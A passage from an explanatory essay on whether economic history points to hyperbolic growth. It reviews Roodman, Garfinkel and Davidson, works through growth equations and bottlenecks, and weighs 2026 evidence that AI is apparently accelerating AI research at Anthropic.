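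The essay never mentions Hanson. Alexander explained in the comments that he had planned to include Christiano's rebuttal of Hanson, but left it out because much of it was beyond his understanding and he would have been "blindly relaying" it.

### Roodman's random histories

A year after the essay, Roodman tested the hyperbolic pattern more formally for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other causes. He assembled GWP estimates covering 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts with 4 million people each producing $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. It therefore has the weakness that Jones found in De Long's series, and mostly reflects population before 1800.

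In Roodman's model, the growth rate again depends on a power of GWP, but random shocks such as plagues and wars repeatedly disrupt output. A shock that shrinks the economy has lasting effects, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. The best-fitting exponent, b, is about 0.55, so the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about three and a half times. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way.

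In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, the median date at which growth reaches infinity is 1527. One simulation gets there before 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000. If the model is even roughly right, the earliest forecasters could not have predicted the date to within a century or two.

Roodman then checked whether the Industrial Revolution fitted the older pattern. He estimated the model from the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time adding the data up to the previous point, and output was again above the 90th percentile. He concluded that 19th-century growth had broken with the past. This counts directly against the essay, and it is stronger evidence than how a graph looks, because the model already allows for acceleration and considerable random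 variation.

The four figures since 1990 were all low. Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with b = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. Actual growth since 2000 averaged about 3.7 percent.

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something important when growth is very fast, such as the time inventions need to spread. When he added natural resources to a related model, the economy exploded and then collapsed as it used them up. He sees the result as evidence that growth is unstable over the long run and could spike or plunge, and he accepts that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. The essay gives a specific reason for this doubt, which is that Roodman's equation extends the old relationship between size and growth past 1960, although extra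 output no longer brings extra people.

### Garfinkel's critique

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed attack on the hyperbolic reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which cites Alexander's essay as a particularly clear summary of the view. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long's output figures for those years depend on the same paragraph, since he took his population estimates from Kremer.

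Garfinkel estimated b from the population data, adding one date at a time. The estimate was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750, so the earlier figures were compatible with plain exponential growth. Giving more weight to longer periods made b significant earlier, but mainly because of a single data point, for 10,000 to 5,000 BC. The full record gives a b above zero, but so would a population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by 2 percent a year. A good fit over the whole of history therefore can't distinguish steady acceleration from a single jump.

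He favoured the jump, partly because it fits what economic historians write. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technological progress at the time. Readers of the essay had raised a similar objection about China, but both points are weak evidence about the world as a whole.

Christiano replied at length in the comments and also argued against growth modes. He said a model with three exponentials should fit better than a hyperbola even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable numbers. He added that it fits badly after 1500, when the data are most reliable and growth accelerates continuously. Garfinkel answered that a real transition need not look like two neat exponentials added together, and that crops from the Americas gave population an unusual boost after 1500.

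Christiano agreed that the early data were very poor, and one of his calculations shows how much the case for acceleration depends on them. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the population of AD 1 was larger than the usual estimates and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is plausible without any acceleration.

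Roodman also replied, objecting that Garfinkel had often tested whether b equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. But Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in separate episodes, as his own results for the 19th century suggested. Garfinkel considered the two readings at least comparably plausible. He added that if growth had jumped twice before, the odds of another jump were probably better than even. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* later called the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

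After Roodman's article came out, some reviewers of Alexander's essay treated the two as companion pieces, and one thought they reached similar conclusions. Alexander and Roodman agree that growth has fallen behind its old trend since about the mid-20th century. They disagree about the Industrial Revolution, where Alexander saw no break in the trend and Roodman found one that chance could not explain under his model.

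## Whether AI could restart the loop

Alexander ends his Slate Star Codex essay by arguing that AI could restore the old link between money and research. In the Malthusian world, he writes, more money meant more food, which meant more people and so more researchers. Since the demographic transition, extra money has mostly just sent more people to college. AI would change this because money would buy more AIs, which would do more research. In his view, the AIs would not need to be much smarter than humans, as long as the computing power available to researchers in a field grew with their money. He expected growth to hit some other bottleneck eventually, but thought things might get "very strange" first.

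The new loop could also run faster than the old one, because a child takes about twenty years to become a researcher and factories can build computers in far less time.

Several readers recognised the idea from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. One of them, MicaiahC, was surprised that Alexander, who had reviewed the book, didn't mention it. Another reader, johan_larson, doubted that researchers were scarce, since many people with doctorates could not find research posts, and blamed a lack of funding instead. But if funding were the only limit, economic growth would already be paying for more research and so for faster growth. One answer, from tfowler11, is that the funding each advance requires may be rising faster than the economy, which amounts to saying that ideas are getting harder to find.

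### Alexander's test

In the comments, broblawsky, who works in energy storage, expected AI to make researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this was enough for hyperbolic growth. He wrote that such growth requires people to be able to speed up research "arbitrarily by throwing money at it". He added that if one AI doubles a researcher's progress, a second AI will not triple it.

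Jones's equation for ideas shows what happens if Alexander's doubt is justified. Suppose AI makes each of N human researchers m times as productive, and m is fixed:

A' = δ · A^φ · (m · N)^λ

When AI arrives, the growth rate of technology A jumps by a factor of m^λ. If φ is below 1, growth then slows, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. It returns to λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of human researchers. This long-run rate does not depend on m. The table uses λ = 1, φ = −1, n = 4 percent and m = 2, meaning that AI doubles every researcher's productivity.

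| Time | Growth of technology per year |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.0 percent |
| On arrival | 4.0 percent |
| 10 years later | 3.0 percent |
| 25 years later | 2.5 percent |
| 50 years later | 2.1 percent |

Technology ends up about 41 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate is back where it started.

A reader called HALtheWise replied that the distinction between helping researchers and replacing them doesn't matter. Farms still need some people, he argued, but tractors have made food output almost independent of what a peasant could once produce. He thought the important question was whether the number of humans needed for a given amount of research keeps falling. He was right, because if research output per human rises in proportion to the number of machines, research can grow without limit even with a constant number of humans. The main question is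 then whether output per human has a ceiling.

JPNunez, another reader, expected a limit to how much AI could help. It might double the speed of work in a field and then reach the end of what it could help people discover. Some of broblawsky's acquaintances hoped to cut the time for each round of research by as much as 75 percent, which would make it four times as fast. Research could not go any faster than that unless something also shortened the remaining quarter.

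### When machines do all the work

At the other extreme, machines replace people in both production and research. Let K be the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI, and s the share of output that goes into building more of them:

Y = A · K

K' = s · A · K

A' = δ · A^φ · K^λ

Even if technology didn't improve, the machines would multiply exponentially. Research effort would then grow exponentially too, which would improve technology and make the machines multiply even faster. Ideas may get much harder to find, but research effort would grow at an ever-increasing rate.

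To see that this reaches infinity on a definite date, let τ be the time left until then and try the solution A = a/τ and K = c/τ^b. The growth rate of K is b/τ. According to the second equation it must also equal s · a/τ, so a = b/s. In the third equation, the left side is proportional to 1/τ² and the right side to 1/τ^(φ + λb). The two match when

b = (2 − φ) / λ

The exponent b is positive for any φ below 2, including negative values, as long as λ is above 0. The constant c can then be chosen to fit. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, Jones's estimate for the whole economy, b is 4. Each time the remaining time halves, technology doubles, the stock of machines grows 16-fold and output grows 32-fold. Economies with other starting points converge on the same pattern.

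The date may still be a long way off. Output on this path grows at a rate of (b + 1)/τ, where τ is the time left before output becomes infinite. With b = 4, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would have 167 years left, and growth would not reach 30 percent until the last 17. How soon that happens depends largely on how cheap the machines are. If a machine produced enough in a year to pay for another, and half of output went into building machines, growth would start at 50 percent a year.

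The result also depends on society reinvesting a steady share of output, and on machines being built faster than they wear out. But the assumption that matters most is that nothing else is scarce. If production also needs something that cannot increase, such as land or human labour, then doubling the machines less than doubles output:

Y = A · K^α, with α below 1

Output now reaches infinity in finite time only if

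λ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

This is Kremer's condition for the Malthusian economy, with machines in place of people. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, it again requires α to exceed two-thirds. The difficulty of finding ideas did not affect the outcome when machines did everything, but it can prevent the explosion once another input is scarce.

### Davidson's report

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) develops a parallel argument in much more economic detail. His colleague Holden Karnofsky prompted him to write the report for Open Philanthropy, and Jones, Roodman and Garfinkel commented on drafts. Davidson defined explosive growth as GWP growing more than 30 percent a year, a rate that doubles the world economy in less than three years.

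Davidson describes the same loop as Alexander, but with AI systems taking the place of people. He says the original loop broke in about 1880 because he looks at income per person in the most advanced economies, which has grown by a steady 2 percent or so a year since 1900. Alexander's date of 1960 comes from figures for the whole world, where the demographic transition came later.

Davidson's second argument does not rely on ancient data. Economists built many growth models to explain the steady growth of the last century or so, and Davidson found that these typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour. More capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. The objections to De Long's figures therefore don't apply to this argument, which makes it a stronger basis for the essay's last step than the essay's own graphs.

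Alexander also notes that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. Unless we better understand why this happened, he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another increase.

In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, however, growth experts forecast on average that world income per person would grow 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, and every one of them thought growth was 90 percent likely to stay below 5 percent. Davidson points out that the survey included growth data only for the 20th century, had no questions about extreme outcomes and did not mention AI. The experts also rated their expertise on the question at only 6 out of 10. Their answers are weak evidence about an economy in which machines do research, though they are good evidence of what economists expect if the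 recent past continues.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would drive explosive growth this century. He also saw at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy would take about fifty years to double, because slower population growth would slow growth in the number of researchers.

### Bottlenecks

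Davidson considers the objection that a few tasks may resist automation and hold back everything else. If a fraction p of the work still needs people, and nothing else can substitute for it, output per person can rise by a factor of at most 1/p, even if machines do the rest instantly. A comment on Thomas Kwa's 2026 LessWrong post about how much AI had sped up research at the AI company Anthropic applies this limit to programming, arguing that if programmers spend half their time on things other than coding, and these are a strict bottleneck, improvements in coding can at most double the output of code. Kwa presented the post's conclusions as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagreed with them.

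A permanent bottleneck of this kind limits Alexander's loop to a fixed multiplier. But p can fall as machines take over more tasks. If p fell from 1/2 to 1/100 over twenty years, the ceiling would rise fiftyfold, or about 22 percent a year. Bottlenecks can therefore rule out infinite output and still allow growth far faster than any on record.

Slow experiments are the same type of bottleneck. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many AIs are available to analyze the results. More funding allows more trials at once, but it can't shorten a series in which each trial depends on the one before.

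In the essay's comments, StevieT argued that energy would end up limiting AI, as it has limited every organism. Basil Marte replied that AI could capture unused energy, for instance with solar panels in the Sahara. Both can be right. The Earth receives energy from sunlight at several thousand times the rate people use energy, so the economy could double about a dozen times at today's energy efficiency. That limit rules out infinite growth but would still allow the strange period that Alexander expected before some bottleneck took hold.

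John Schilling thought the problem would be adoption. An invention affects growth only when people use it widely, and those at the top of the existing system lose status if a better one replaces it. AI would not help, he wrote, unless AI scientists were better than human ones at writing grant proposals and persuading people to adopt their ideas. He assumed humans would still decide what to fund and use. His argument seems a good reason to expect delays, especially where regulators or professions control access, but it is weaker where a company can use its own AI without anyone else's approval.

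### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence on Alexander's test comes from AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

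The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than open-ended research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

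A doubling could be the start of Alexander's loop, or it could be a fixed multiplier with m at about 2. Telling them apart requires seeing whether research keeps getting faster as spending on AI rises and the number of human researchers stays the same. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Alexander's test is whether it compounds, and one estimate of the current speed can't show that.

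Trends in AI capabilities leave the same doubt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. A hyperbola would produce a falling doubling time, but so would a single jump from one steady trend to a faster one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared these possibilities on four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. On those three, two separate straight-line trends were the best predictor of data the researchers had held back, ahead of a hyperbola. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, a new type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. The record is short, but it looks more like a jump than a continuous acceleration.

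In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also estimates how much of its research its AI model, Claude, does. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives details of the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work was automated. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

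The ratings come from the company's own model, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The rise since February is more informative, because any steady bias in the ratings would affect both figures. It suggests p is falling quickly, at least for the kinds of task Anthropic counted. However, humans still supervise all of this work, and their supervision could become the bottleneck if everything else speeds up.

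Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate than doing the work. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This test is closer to Alexander's idea of a machine researcher than any figure for how much code AI writes, though running a research programme takes much more than picking one step.

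### From AI research to the whole economy

The loop inside an AI company is shorter than the one in Alexander's essay. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and none of this has to pass through the output of farms and factories. Let A now be the quality of AI software and C the company's computing power, so that the research effort is A · C:

A' = δ · A^φ · (A · C)^λ

If C is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), which rises only if φ + λ is above 1. If λ is 1, φ must be above zero. Jones's figure of 0.8 for computer chips would meet this condition, unlike his figure of −2 for the whole economy, but neither was measured on AI software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no strong diminishing returns so far. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build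 their own successors.

More computers would make Alexander's condition easier to meet. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the most extreme of three scenarios set out by Anthropic, in which AI is fully self-improving and only computing power limits the pace. This scenario comes close to meeting the condition, since money buys computing power. But the pace would then also depend on the rest of the economy, which has to build the chips, power stations and data centres.

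Even a great acceleration in AI research might take years to appear in world output. Suppose an industry makes up 1 percent of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. World output grows by only about 4 percent in the first year. Growth passes 30 percent in the seventh year, if the industry can keep doubling.

World output growth has shown no such rise from the roughly 3 percent a year that Davidson took as normal. This is weak evidence against the essay's last step, because the AI speed-up at Anthropic is so recent. The evidence would be much stronger if AI research kept accelerating for another decade and world growth stayed near 3 percent.
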